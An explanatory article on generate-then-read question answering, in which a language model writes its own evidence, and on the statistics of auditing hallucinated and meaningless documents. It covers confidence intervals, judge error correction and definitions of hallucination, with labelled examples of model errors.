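# Hallucinated and meaningless text in documents that language models write as evidence

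## Documents written by a model instead of retrieved

Open-domain question answering is the task of answering factual questions on any subject without being given a passage that contains the answer. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) gives "Who first voiced Meg on Family Guy?" and "Where was the 8th Dalai Lama born?" as examples. The system that answers is usually a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. It can answer from what it retained in training, from a passage that a search program has fetched, or from a passage on the question that it first writes itself. A passage written by the model often reads like an encyclopedia entry, even though it was not taken from an encyclopedia.

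### Three routes to an answer

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, tested how well T5, a Google language model, could answer questions from memory alone. They trained it further on questions and answers, then gave it questions without any supporting text, which they compare to a closed-book exam. Its answers could come only from its parametric memory, the numerical weights adjusted in training. Larger versions of T5 answered more questions correctly. Roberts and colleagues note as a drawback that the model gives no indication of where an answer came from and "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure".

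Retrieval lets a model consult documents when it answers a question. Karpukhin and colleagues cut the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each. One neural network converts every passage into a list of 768 numbers, another does the same for the question, and the retriever returns the passages whose lists best match the question's. Older retrievers match keywords, so they have trouble connecting a "bad guy" in the question with a "villain" in the passage. A model called the reader then produces the answer from the question and the retrieved passages. Anyone who doubts a passage can look up the article it came from.

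In *Generate Rather Than Retrieve*, Yu, Iter and colleagues (2022) kept the reader but replaced the retriever with a large language model that writes a background document for each question. They called the method GenRead, short for generate-then-read. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) had already listed "explicitly asking models to recall relevant knowledge" as one possible remedy for poor closed-book answers.

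A language model can answer the question "Who played Lionel in the British sitcom 'As Time Goes By'?" in three ways. A model that answers from memory receives the question followed by "The answer is" and continues with a name. With retrieval, the reader receives a Wikipedia passage on the English actor Geoffrey Dyson Palmer, which lists Lionel Hardcastle among his roles, and answers "Geoffrey Dyson Palmer". With generate-then-read, the model first writes a few sentences about the sitcom, including its BBC One dates and its two stars, and the reader answers "Geoffrey Palmer".

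Both answers are right, but the automatic scoring rejected the second one, which came from the generated document, because the answer key held only the full name. The document also wrongly describes Palmer as "also a writer on the show"; Bob Larbey wrote it. Yu and colleagues present the case as an example of an incomplete answer key and do not mention the false detail.

### How the tests keep score

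The scoring rule in that example is exact match, the share of questions for which the model's answer is identical to an accepted answer after lowercasing and removing articles, punctuation and extra spaces. It penalizes models that phrase answers freely. Roberts and colleagues reviewed 150 T5 answers that exact match had rejected and judged only 62% of them to be wrong. The rest were phrased differently from the accepted answer, were correct but missing from the key, or responded to questions that nobody could answer without knowing the date or article behind them.

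Recall@K, which is computed before any reader sees the documents, is the share of questions for which at least one of the first K documents contains an accepted answer. The check only matches strings, so a document can count even if the sentence containing the answer is false. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the question asks for the name of the districts east of the Jordan River, and the accepted answers are "Jordan" and "Golan Heights". Several of the generated documents identify these districts as the West Bank, which lies west of the river. All ten documents sampled from a single prompt still count as containing the answer because each includes the word "Jordan", which is also in the question.

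Most of the experiments use three sets of questions. Natural Questions contains real Google search queries, with answers that human annotators marked in Wikipedia articles. TriviaQA contains questions from trivia and quiz-league websites. The questions in WebQuestions come from Google's search suggestions, and the answers are entries in Freebase, a database of facts.

### Generate-then-read, step by step

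In the simplest version of GenRead, the model gets no training examples. Yu and colleagues prompted InstructGPT, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, with "Generate a background document from Wikipedia to answer the given question", followed by the question. Nothing is retrieved from Wikipedia at this step, so the word "Wikipedia" can only influence the content and style of what the model writes. The model produced its text by greedy decoding, which means taking the most probable next word-piece every time. The researchers then put the document and the question into a second prompt, which instructed the same model, with the same weights, to answer from the passage.

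The formal version treats the document as a hidden step between question and answer. Write q for the question, a for an answer and d for a document:

p(a|q) = Σ_d p(a|d,q) · p(d|q)

The probability of an answer is a weighted sum over every document the model might write on the question. Each term is the probability of the answer for a reader of that document, p(a|d,q), weighted by the probability that the model writes the document, p(d|q). Nobody can compute this sum over all possible documents, so Yu and colleagues approximate it with a single document, ideally the most probable one. Greedy decoding takes little compute but does not always find that document. With only one document, the weight p(d|q) is the same for every candidate answer, so the choice of answer depends only on p(a|d,q) for the document the model wrote.

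Generating only the most probable document is a reasonable shortcut when the probable documents agree, but it can change the answer when they disagree. Suppose a model would write one document naming Smith with probability 0.4 and two different documents naming Jones with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25, and the reader copies whatever name it finds. Summed over all three documents, Jones has probability 0.6 and Smith has 0.4. The shortcut generates only the Smith document, so the reader answers Smith.

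Sampling several documents and taking a vote gets closer to the sum. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, did this with a related method in which the model recites a passage from memory and then answers. They sampled 20 recitations per question, had the model answer from each, and kept the most common answer. Compared with asking for the answer directly, this raised exact-match scores on Natural Questions from 25.8% to 28.7% for Google's PaLM-62B and from 31.5% to 35.8% for OpenAI's Codex, with five worked examples in the prompt.

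GenRead also has a version for several documents, in which a smaller reader, trained on the dataset in question, takes in ten of them together. The difficulty is that ten documents from one prompt tend to repeat each other, even when the model picks its words partly at random. Yu and colleagues therefore varied the examples in the prompt:

1. Obtain one document for every question in the training set, from the model or from a simple retriever.
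2. Convert each question-document pair into a list of 12,288 numbers with GPT-3, and sort the lists into K clusters of similar pairs.
3. Pick five pairs from one cluster, show them to the model as examples, and have it write a document for the new question. Repeat for every cluster, which gives K documents.

With ten documents, prompting the model with examples picked by cluster raised recall on Natural Questions from 66.2% under random sampling to 70.9%. The gains on TriviaQA and WebQuestions were below two points. In a separate comparison on Natural Questions, examples picked at random from the whole training set reached 69.2% and examples picked by cluster reached 70.6%, so most of the benefit there seems to come from showing the model varied examples rather than from the clusters.

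More varied documents are still not independent evidence, because the same weights generate all ten and a mistake in parametric memory can turn up in several of them. Yu and colleagues print three cluster-prompted documents for the Jordan River question. One correctly gives the East Bank, another gives the West Bank again, and the third puts both the West Bank and the Gaza Strip east of the river.

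### Why it helps to write first

It is not obvious that any of this should work. When one model does both the writing and the reading, no information enters that was not already in its weights. The scores improve anyway. These are the exact-match results that Yu and colleagues report for InstructGPT, in percent:

| Dataset | Answer directly | Write a document, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 20.9 | 28.0 |
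| TriviaQA | 57.5 | 59.0 |
| WebQuestions | 18.6 | 24.6 |

The average gain is 4.9 points based on the paper's table, although 6.9 is the figure in its text. There is hardly any gain on TriviaQA.

Yu and colleagues attribute the gain to how language models are trained. The models learn by continuing documents, so writing a document is closer to their training than answering a quiz question is. Sun and colleagues compare the model to a student asked for the tenth decimal of π. The student has probably never read a sentence that states it, but may well have memorised "3.14159 26535", and can write that down and count to the tenth digit after the point.

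Later work supports this by distinguishing the facts a model has stored from those it can recall when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original article text leading up to the fact and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them when asked plain questions in several phrasings. Letting models write out intermediate text before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly, and only 5–20% of the facts that they had not stored. This difference would be expected if writing mostly helps models recall what they already know. Models recalled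 facts best when given the text that normally comes before them, and a generated document may help because it provides something similar.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two mechanisms in *Thinking to Recall*, one of which does not depend on the content of the reasoning. When they replaced the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Flash writes before an answer with repetitions of "Let me think.", accuracy on 1,000 short factual questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Apparently the model can use the extra computing steps whatever the words are. But filler never helped as much as real reasoning, and beyond about 2,000 tokens, adding more made the answers worse.

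The other mechanism is priming by related facts. When asked for the 10th king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name. Gekhman and colleagues then took the facts from the model's written reasoning, which listed the kings in order, removed the statement that gave the answer, and supplied the rest as context with reasoning switched off. The model then answered correctly, but with meaningless filler of the same length it named the 7th king. This experiment is very close to generate-then-read, because the model is reading text that it wrote earlier. False facts in the reasoning were associated with more wrong answers, which suggests that errors in generated text are a danger for generate-then-read too.

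Some models probably benefit more than others from writing a document. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) found that models did 6.9% worse on average when forced to skip their reasoning, so models that reason before answering already get some of this help without a separate document. Gekhman and colleagues saw smaller gains in more capable models. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, can improve direct recall without written reasoning, even on facts absent from that training. The gains in the table come from a 2022 model, and a newer one may gain less from writing a document for itself.

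None of these explanations guarantees that the document is true. Writing about a topic may help a model recall a fact it has stored, but a model without that fact can write an equally fluent page. Some documents don't even address the question. Asked who got the first Nobel Prize in Physics, InstructGPT correctly wrote that Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen received it in 1901, but the model that Liao, He and colleagues (2024) built in *Awakening Augmented Generation* wrote "The Nobel Prize is not a prize in itself." Liao and colleagues checked 100 generated documents and reported that 4% were hallucinated and 6% meaningless. They considered the impact of the hallucinations relatively minor.

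## An audit of 100 generated documents and what its numbers can show

Liao and colleagues report their check of 100 documents in one paragraph and a small table in an appendix. The documents are unusual and differ a good deal from those InstructGPT wrote for GenRead.

### A small model that imitates compressed passages

GenRead depends on a model with 175 billion weights. Liao and colleagues wanted to avoid using either a model that large or a retriever, so they trained T5-large, which has 770 million weights, to write the background document. For each training question, they took five retrieved passages and shortened them with LongLLMLingua, a program that deletes words carrying little information. They then trained T5 to produce the shortened text from the question alone, so the system needs no retriever after training. They used 30,000 training questions each from Natural Questions and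 TriviaQA, and all 3,417 from WebQuestions.

This training pushes T5 towards text that looks like a compressed passage on the question. No step checks whether a statement is true, so T5 can produce text in the right style even when it has not learned the answer. The text is also rather broken. The document that Liao and colleagues print for a question about Henri Matisse contains "In 19 he returned to study art" and shortens the painter Nicolas Poussin's name to "Nicolas Pous". But it is short, at about 280 tokens (word-pieces), compared with 1,540 for the ten documents that ChatGPT wrote on the same question.

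A second network turns the question and the document into a small set of extra weights for the reader. A bad document can therefore affect the answer both through the text the reader takes in and through those weights.

### What the audit reports and what it leaves out

Liao and colleagues classed 4 of the 100 documents as hallucinated and 6 as "meaningless text, such as repeated values", and they give one example of each. They base their view that the hallucinations have little impact only on how often they occur, because their analysis does not compare answers based on sound documents with answers based on faulty ones.

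They do not say which datasets the 100 documents came from or how they chose them. The test sets contain 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, 11,313 from TriviaQA and 2,032 from WebQuestions. About two thirds of a random sample from the combined sets would be TriviaQA documents, compared with one third if each set contributed equally. At least part of the sample probably came from Natural Questions, since the example of a meaningless document answers a question that Yu and colleagues list under Natural Questions.

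The mix could matter a great deal. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), an annotator found hallucinations in 30.3% of three small language models' answers to TriviaQA questions, but in 72.3% of the same models' answers to HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts.

Liao and colleagues also don't report how many people judged the documents, what instructions they had, what they checked the statements against or how often they agreed. Annotators can disagree on labels like these. In *HIVE* (2026), a project on detecting hallucinations, two annotators checked 120 model outputs. They agreed in 94% of cases on whether an output was correct, but in only 83% on the type of hallucination. T5's documents pose an extra difficulty because a judge has to decide when a compressed text with missing words becomes meaningless.

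A high rate of agreement can be misleading when errors are rare. Suppose two judges each mark four of 100 documents as hallucinated, but only two documents are marked by both. The judges agree on 96 documents, yet each did not mark half of the documents the other marked. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level expected from chance and 1 when agreement is perfect, is only 0.48 here. The annotators for *HIVE* reached a kappa of 0.88 on correctness and 0.80 on type.

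It is also unclear whether one document can fall into both categories. If it can, the number of faulty documents could be anywhere from six to ten.

### The 100 cases in the GenRead paper

Yu and colleagues had done a similar exercise two years earlier. They went through 100 of GenRead's answers to Natural Questions and sorted them by what had gone wrong, if anything:

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
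| Correct answer | 49 |
| Faulty label: the right answer changes over time | 13 |
| Faulty label: the answer key is incomplete | 16 |
| Document failure: hallucination | 8 |
| Document failure: the answer is missing | 4 |
| Reading error: a document had the answer and the reader missed it | 10 |

Yu and colleagues report 12 reading errors in their running text but 10 in their table. The 12 needs correcting, because the text also says that 22 answers were wrong for reasons other than the labels, and 12 document failures plus 12 reading errors would make 24. With 10 reading errors, the total is 22 and all the categories add up to 100.

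The 29 faulty labels are problems with the test more than with GenRead, so they are worth setting aside. Of the remaining 71 questions, GenRead answered 49 correctly (69%), missed 12 because of the documents (17%) and missed 10 because of the reader (14%). Hallucinations account for 8 of the missed questions, or 11% of the 71.

The 8% from this study is a share of questions, while the 4% from Liao and colleagues is a share of documents, so we can't conclude from them that the small T5 model hallucinates half as often as InstructGPT. Yu and colleagues appear to have used the version of GenRead that reads ten documents per question, because they write that in every document failure "none of the generated documents contain the correct answer". Their score of 49% is also closer to that version's score on the full test set, which is 45.6% with its larger reader, than to the single-document version's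 28.0%.

Yu and colleagues count a hallucination only if the final answer is wrong and none of the ten documents contains the right one, so their count leaves out many false statements. For example, the Geoffrey Palmer document gives a false detail about who wrote the sitcom, but the case is classed under incomplete answer keys. A judge counting documents with at least one false statement would have marked it as hallucinated.

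The per-document rate also can't easily be converted into a per-question rate. Suppose 4% of single documents contain a hallucination and a reader sees ten documents per question. If the errors are independent, 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34% of questions, will come with at least one hallucinated document. If the errors all cluster on the same questions, because the model lacks the same facts each time it writes, the figure is 4%. If no question gets more than one, it is 40%. The share of questions for which all ten documents are wrong could be between zero and 4%. Ten documents from the same weights are not independent, so the share of questions with at least one hallucinated document is probably between 4% and 34%, but neither study has the data to narrow that range.

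### How much 100 documents can show

Even if Liao and colleagues drew their documents at random and judged every one correctly, the true rate among all the documents their model writes could differ from 4% by chance. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the sample. The conventional level is 95%, which means that intervals calculated this way should contain the true rate in 95% of repeated samples.

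The textbook interval for an observed rate p in a sample of n is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1−p)/n)

The textbook 95% confidence interval for a rate of 4 in 100 runs from 0.2% to 7.8%. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages from large samples follow a bell curve, and it works badly for rare events in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of model evaluations with known true rates. With 100 items, the textbook intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. When a sample has no errors, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the rate were known exactly.

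Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead. It keeps every true rate θ that is close enough to the observed rate, with the expected chance error computed from θ itself:

|p − θ| ≤ 1.96 · √(θ(1−θ)/n)

Solving for θ, and writing z for 1.96, gives the two ends:

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

These are the results for the two studies:

| Finding | Count in 100 | 95% Wilson interval |
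|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated documents, Liao and colleagues | 4 | 1.6–9.8% |
| Meaningless documents, Liao and colleagues | 6 | 2.8–12.5% |
| Either fault, if no document has both | 10 | 5.5–17.4% |
| Questions lost to hallucination, Yu and colleagues | 8 | 4.1–15.0% |

So the sample fits any true rate from about one hallucinated document in sixty to about one in ten. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian method, which treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely and then updates on the sample. For 4 in 100, it gives the same range of 1.6% to 9.8%. If the true rate is exactly 4%, Wilson intervals from samples of 100 contain it 93.6% of the time, slightly below the intended 95%, while intervals from the textbook formula contain it 90.6% of the time.

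Even if the two studies had counted the same thing, their results of 4 in 100 and 8 in 100 would not show that the true rates differ. The difference is four percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −3 to +11. If two systems had the same true rate and their two samples of 100 contained 12 hallucinations in total, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 8 would occur by chance about 37% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 4% and 8% requires around 550 documents from each system.

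The audit's comparison of the two faults is just as weak. Liao and colleagues found six meaningless documents and four hallucinated ones. If both faults were equally common, ten faulty documents would split at least that unevenly about three times out of four.

Precision gets expensive quickly. To estimate a rate p to within a margin E, an auditor needs about

n = 1.96² · p(1−p) / E²

documents. At a rate of 4%, a margin of two points takes about 370 documents, one point takes about 1,475, and half a point takes about 5,900. Halving the margin always quadruples the work. If a careful check takes ten minutes per document, the sample for a margin of one point would keep one person busy for six working weeks, so it is easy to see why researchers stop at 100. A sample of 100 is still good enough to rule some things out. Under the assumptions above, it would be very surprising if a quarter of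 the documents were hallucinated.

### When an audit finds no errors

Even when a sample contains no errors, the documents it was drawn from may also contain some. If the true error rate is r, the chance that n random documents contain no error is (1−r)ⁿ. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for estimating how many records in a database meet a criterion, gives the example of a 1% rate. A sample of 1,000 records would then contain no matches only about once in 23,000 tries, so finding none makes a 1% rate hard to believe. The usual upper bound is the rate at which there would still be a 5% chance of finding none. This is roughly 3/n, so the calculation is called the rule of three. *SignalCount* uses a 10% chance, which lowers the bound to 2.303/n. If Liao and colleagues had found no hallucinations in their 100 documents, a true rate of up to about 3% would still have been plausible.

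The hard part is choosing the sample size, n. *Automated Review Generation Method Based on Large Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which Claude 2, an Anthropic model, reads chemistry articles, answers 35 questions about each one and writes a review article from the answers. A doctoral student checked the 875 answers for 25 randomly chosen articles and found no fabricated content. Wu and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0%, with a 95% interval up to 0.485%, and state in their abstract that the method brings the risk of hallucination below 0.5%.

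The 875 answers are not the denominator of that rate. Wu and colleagues also report an accuracy of 95.77% and a recall of 57.47% (recall here is the share of the relevant content that the model extracted properly). Together with zero false positives, only one set of whole numbers fits these percentages:

- In 788 cases, the article did not address the question and the model correctly reported nothing.
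- In 50 cases, the model correctly extracted relevant content.
- In 37 cases, the model missed relevant content or extracted only part of it.

A false positive rate leaves out the cases with relevant content, so its denominator is 788, and the published 0.485% is the correct Wilson upper bound for 0 in 788. In nearly all of those cases the right response was to write nothing. But a reader of the finished review wants to know how often its statements are made up, and that rate should count only the cases in which the model wrote something. There were between 50 and 87 of these, depending on how many of the 37 failures were partial extractions. With no fabrication found, the upper bound is about 7% for 50 cases and 4% for 87, roughly ten times the published figure.

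The answers are not independent either, because each article contributed 35 of them, and one confusing article could cause several wrong answers. In the worst case, where errors always affect whole articles, the effective sample size is 25 and the rule of three allows an error rate of up to 11%. Bowyer and colleagues tested the standard adjustment for clustered data and found that it also gives unreliable intervals when samples are small. An audit of GenRead would have the same problem if it took ten documents on each of ten questions and treated all 100 as independent.

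Wu and colleagues found far more errors in another part of their system, which extracts catalyst properties such as composition and performance. The student checked 350 final results from this part, and the reported percentages imply 18 false positives, mostly correct numbers with the wrong unit or definition. Wu and colleagues report this as a false positive rate of 18.75%, which is 18 out of 96. As a share of the 268 values that the system reported, it is 6.7%. Both figures are correct, but readers can't tell which one they are seeing unless the denominator is given.

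### When the judge makes mistakes

All of these intervals assume that the judge is always right. In practice a judge, whether a person or a model, will miss some hallucinations and mark some sound documents as hallucinated. Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated documents that the judge marks, and specificity is the share of sound documents that the judge passes. The marked documents are a mixture of real hallucinations and false alarms:

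observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that judge other models. Liao and colleagues report neither sensitivity nor specificity. Here is what their 4% would become for different judges:

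| Sensitivity | Specificity 100% | Specificity 99% | Specificity 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.4% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 8.0% | 6.1% | 2.1% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 15.8% | 5.9% |

At a specificity of 96%, the expected false alarms would account for all four flagged documents, so the corrected rate is zero. At any lower specificity the corrected rate is negative, which means that the assumed specificity does not fit the sample or that chance has distorted the count. When errors are rare, small changes in specificity have a large effect on the corrected rate because most of the documents are sound and could be wrongly flagged.

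Low sensitivity seems the bigger worry when a person checks fluent text, because it is easy to verify the sentence with the answer and skim the rest. Model judges can be even less sensitive. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a model judge monitoring transaction agents caught about 20% of failure patterns, which is why the table includes the last row.

That work also covers the case in which a judge reports no failures. The correction is then useless, because the output may be good or the judge may be unable to detect the failure, and only independent human checks can show which is true. The rule of three has the same weakness, because it also depends on the checker noticing failures. If the doctoral student in Wu and colleagues' study would have noticed 80% of fabrications, the upper bounds on the fabrication rate would be about a quarter higher.

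Sensitivity and specificity have to be estimated from a calibration set, meaning documents whose correct labels are known, and a small set is of little help when errors are rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviews were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, it found 61 of the 70 similar pairs (sensitivity 87.1%) and correctly rejected 91 of the other 94 (specificity 96.8%). If a judge with exactly these rates gave an observed error rate of 4%, the corrected rate would be 1.0%. But the Wilson interval for 91 out of 94 runs from 91.0% to 98.9%. With a specificity of 98.9%, the corrected rate would be 3.4%, and with 96% or lower it would be zero or negative. The calibration set was adequate for the paper's purpose, but it would leave the true rate behind an observed 4% almost entirely undetermined.

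The corrected estimate becomes unstable when the judge's marks are only slightly better than chance, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. Sensitivity plus specificity is then close to 1, so the formula divides by a number near zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states the correction only for judges that mark faulty outputs more often than sound ones.

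The calibration must also use the same unit as the audit. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of true statements, a document with 20 true statements gets through without a false alarm 0.99²⁰ of the time, or about 82%. Using the statement-level specificity of 99% instead of this 82% in the formula for a document-level rate would give a badly wrong answer. Sensitivity rises at the document level, since a document with three false statements gives the judge three chances to catch one.

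### Getting more out of the human labels

Human checking is the expensive part of an audit. Stratified sampling is one of two main ways to learn more from the same amount of checking. The auditor divides the documents into groups, or strata, that probably differ in how often they fail, samples at random within each group, and weights each group's failure rate by its share of all documents.

Suppose a model has written 10,000 documents and a simple program marks 1,000 of them as suspicious, say because they contain unusual names or repeated phrases. An auditor checks 100 of the suspicious documents and finds 30 hallucinated, then checks 400 of the rest and finds four. The estimate is

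0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 1% = 3.9%

Dividing the 34 hallucinated documents by the 500 checked would give 6.8%, which is too high because the auditor sampled more documents where errors were common. The weighted estimate has a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for a plain random sample of 500. A plain random sample would need about 910 documents to match that margin.

The groups can be based on unreliable information. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) grouped multiple-choice answers by the confidence that the answering model had stated. The stated confidence was often badly inflated, but this does not bias the estimated accuracy, because confidence only determines which group an answer goes into. In simulated audits of GPT-5.5 with 200 human labels each, the typical error of the estimate was 2.46 percentage points when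 the auditor sampled each group in proportion to its size. Taking equal numbers from every group raised the error to 4.56 points, because most answers were in a few large groups that then received too few checks. A plain random sample of 200 would have an error of about 2.8 points, slightly more than with proportional sampling and much less than with equal sampling.

The other approach is to let a model judge all the documents and use human labels to correct it. One way to do this is the Rogan–Gladen formula. Another is prediction-powered inference, which *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains as combining a small labelled sample with a large number of machine predictions. Applied to hallucinated documents, it gives

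estimate = human rate on the small sample + λ × (machine rate on all documents − machine rate on the small sample)

If the machine marks a larger share of documents in the full collection than in the small sample, the sample probably has a smaller share of faulty documents than the collection, so the estimate is raised. The number λ sets how much the machine's marks affect the estimate. For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is unbiased even if the machine is biased, because the machine's bias appears in both machine rates and cancels out.

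For example, a machine judge marks 7% of 10,000 new documents as hallucinated. A person checks a separate random sample of 500 from the same model and finds 20 hallucinated, or 4%. The machine marks 33 of the 500 (6.6%), including 15 of the 20 that the person found. The human labels alone give a margin of error of 1.7 points. With λ = 1, the margin grows to 1.9 points because the machine's mistakes add more noise than its extra documents remove. The best value of λ is about 0.42, which gives an estimate of 4.2% with a margin of 1.4 points. Matching that precision with human labels alone would take about 715 of them, so the gain is useful but modest.

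The machine in this example agrees with the person on 95% of documents, but a judge that never marked anything would agree on 96%. Choi and colleagues found the same problem in real judges. They paired eight models as judges and subjects in 56 combinations. For each pairing, they calculated whether calibrating the judge for the Rogan–Gladen correction would take fewer human labels than a direct random audit. It did in only six pairings on a text benchmark and in none on a benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet calibrating it would take four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. The comparison also favored the judges, because it left out the cost of running them and the work of finding suitable calibration examples.

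The right method for an audit depends partly on how many models it covers. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, one calibration set for the Rogan–Gladen correction can serve several models, provided the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on all of them. That is a strong assumption when the texts differ as much as T5's compressed notes and InstructGPT's smooth paragraphs. Prediction-powered inference avoids it by using human labels for documents from the model under audit. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the mathematics of the correction and its uncertainty for large samples. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) combines stratification with prediction-powered inference, both of which save human labels. It corrects the judge's errors separately within each stratum, which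 helps if the judge is reliable on some kinds of documents and poor on others.

### What a good audit report states

None of this requires a long report. A page is enough for the following:

- **Which documents the sample represents.** This means the model, the prompt, the questions and the method of selection. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* is a good example: its sample has 300 random questions, about 100 from each of three datasets, with answers from the same three models to every question. It also warns that the sample is meant for comparing labelling methods and does not estimate how common hallucinations are in general.
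- **What counts as one error.** The report should define the categories, state whether they can overlap, and make clear whether the rate is per statement, per document or per question.
- **Who judged, and with what evidence.** For *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), two annotators with graduate training in language technology checked 500 model outputs without knowing which model had written them. They had the question, the accepted answers and the full output in front of them, and classed 493 as genuine hallucinations. All 500 came from answers that an automatic procedure had already classed as confident errors, so the result shows how often that procedure is right when it reports an error. It cannot show how many errors the procedure misses.
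- **How often the judges agreed on the faulty documents.** Overall agreement is too easy to achieve when most documents are fine. Where the judges disagreed, readers also need to know who decided.
- **The raw counts and an interval.** The interval should allow for documents that belong together. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, the researchers repeatedly resampled whole papers instead of single pairs, and varied the judge's sensitivity and specificity at the same time, so that the final interval reflected both sources of uncertainty.
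- **The documents themselves, with their labels.** At the length of the Matisse example, the ten faulty documents that Liao and colleagues counted would take up only a few pages, and other researchers could then judge them for themselves.

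## What counts as a hallucinated fact, and why models write them

A 2023 survey led by Ziwei Ji defined hallucination as "generated content that is either nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". This widely used definition works for summaries and translations, but it doesn't fit background documents that a model writes from memory, because the model is given only a question and no source content.

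### False, invented, outdated or beside the point

If the document is going to stand in for retrieved evidence, it is sensible to judge it against facts about the world. A hallucinated fact is then a false or invented statement that the document presents as true. A false statement contradicts the record, such as by giving a wrong release date, while an invented one describes something that has no record because it doesn't exist. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested for invention by asking 13 models about made-up things, such as an animal called Penapis lusitanica and a printer brand called JetPrintIMIO. GPT-4o answered as if the things were real 42% of the time, Mistral-7B 86% and Llama-3.1-405B 7%.

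Other statements are harder to classify. An outdated statement, which used to be true, misleads readers as much as any other false statement, but an auditor should count it separately because the remedy is newer data. Unverifiable statements also need their own category, because no available source can show whether they are true. A true statement that doesn't answer the question is not a hallucination, although a document made up of such statements is useless as evidence.

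Bang and colleagues use the word differently. For them a hallucination is output that is inconsistent with the model's training data (extrinsic) or with the text in its prompt (intrinsic). Agreement with the world is a separate matter, which they call factuality. The two standards often give different verdicts:

| Statement in a generated document | True of the world? | Hallucination for Bang and colleagues? |
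|---|---|---|
| Will Byers dies in the first episode of *Stranger Things* | No | Yes, if the training data cover the plot |
| Penapis lusitanica lives in rivers | No, there is no such animal | Yes |
| The latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo (from a model trained in 2023) | Not since 2024 | No |
| A popular myth that the model picked up from the web | No | No |
| An actor disliked the script (no source mentions it) | Unknown | Probably, since no training text supports it |
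| *Deadpool* is a 2016 film (for a question about the next film) | Yes | No |

They argue for the split because the facts of the world change and people dispute them, while the training data are fixed. The remedies also differ, since a model that declines when it is unsure will hallucinate less without learning anything, whereas retrieval supplies facts it lacks. They therefore object to measuring hallucination with TruthfulQA, a popular benchmark, because its questions mostly catch models repeating human misconceptions.

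Checking a claim against a model's training data is difficult because hardly anyone outside the developer can search the data, which also contain contradictions. Bang and colleagues avoid the search by writing questions from Wikipedia articles and assuming that every model trained on them. A myth in a generated document misinforms its readers even if the model learned it from the training data. Factuality is therefore the better standard for auditing evidence, though the training-data standard is more useful for finding out why an error occurred.

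In generate-then-read, the generated document becomes part of the reader's input. If the reader repeats a false statement from the document, its answer is wrong, but it is not an intrinsic hallucination because it matches the input.

### The definitions on printed examples

Liao and colleagues show one hallucinated document from their audit. Asked when the next Deadpool film would come out, their small T5 model wrote that *Deadpool* is a 2016 American superhero film based on the Marvel Comics character, "produced by Marvel Studios and distributed by Walt Disney Studios Motion Pictures". The paper gives the correct answer as May 18, 2018, the release date of *Deadpool 2*.

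Most of that sentence is true, but the credits are false. 20th Century Fox released the film, Marvel Studios did not produce it, and Disney bought Fox's film business only in 2019. The wording looks like the standard opening of articles on the many films Marvel Studios made for Disney, so the model probably completed a familiar pattern.

Liao and colleagues don't explain what they objected to. The label is right if they objected to the credits, though that error has nothing to do with the question. If they objected to the missing release date, the label is wrong, because the document only fails to answer the question. They print the date next to the document and don't mention the credits, which suggests that they were comparing documents with answers. Their answer was also out of date by early 2024, when the next film was *Deadpool & Wolverine*, so a document with current information would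 have failed the comparison.

A document from GenRead is a clearer case. Asked who died in the first episode of *Stranger Things*, InstructGPT wrote that a monster called the Demogorgon kills Will Byers. Will only goes missing in that episode. As Yu and colleagues point out, his apparent death later in the season is faked, and he is alive at the end. The false statement directly answers the question, and GenRead's final answer was "Will".

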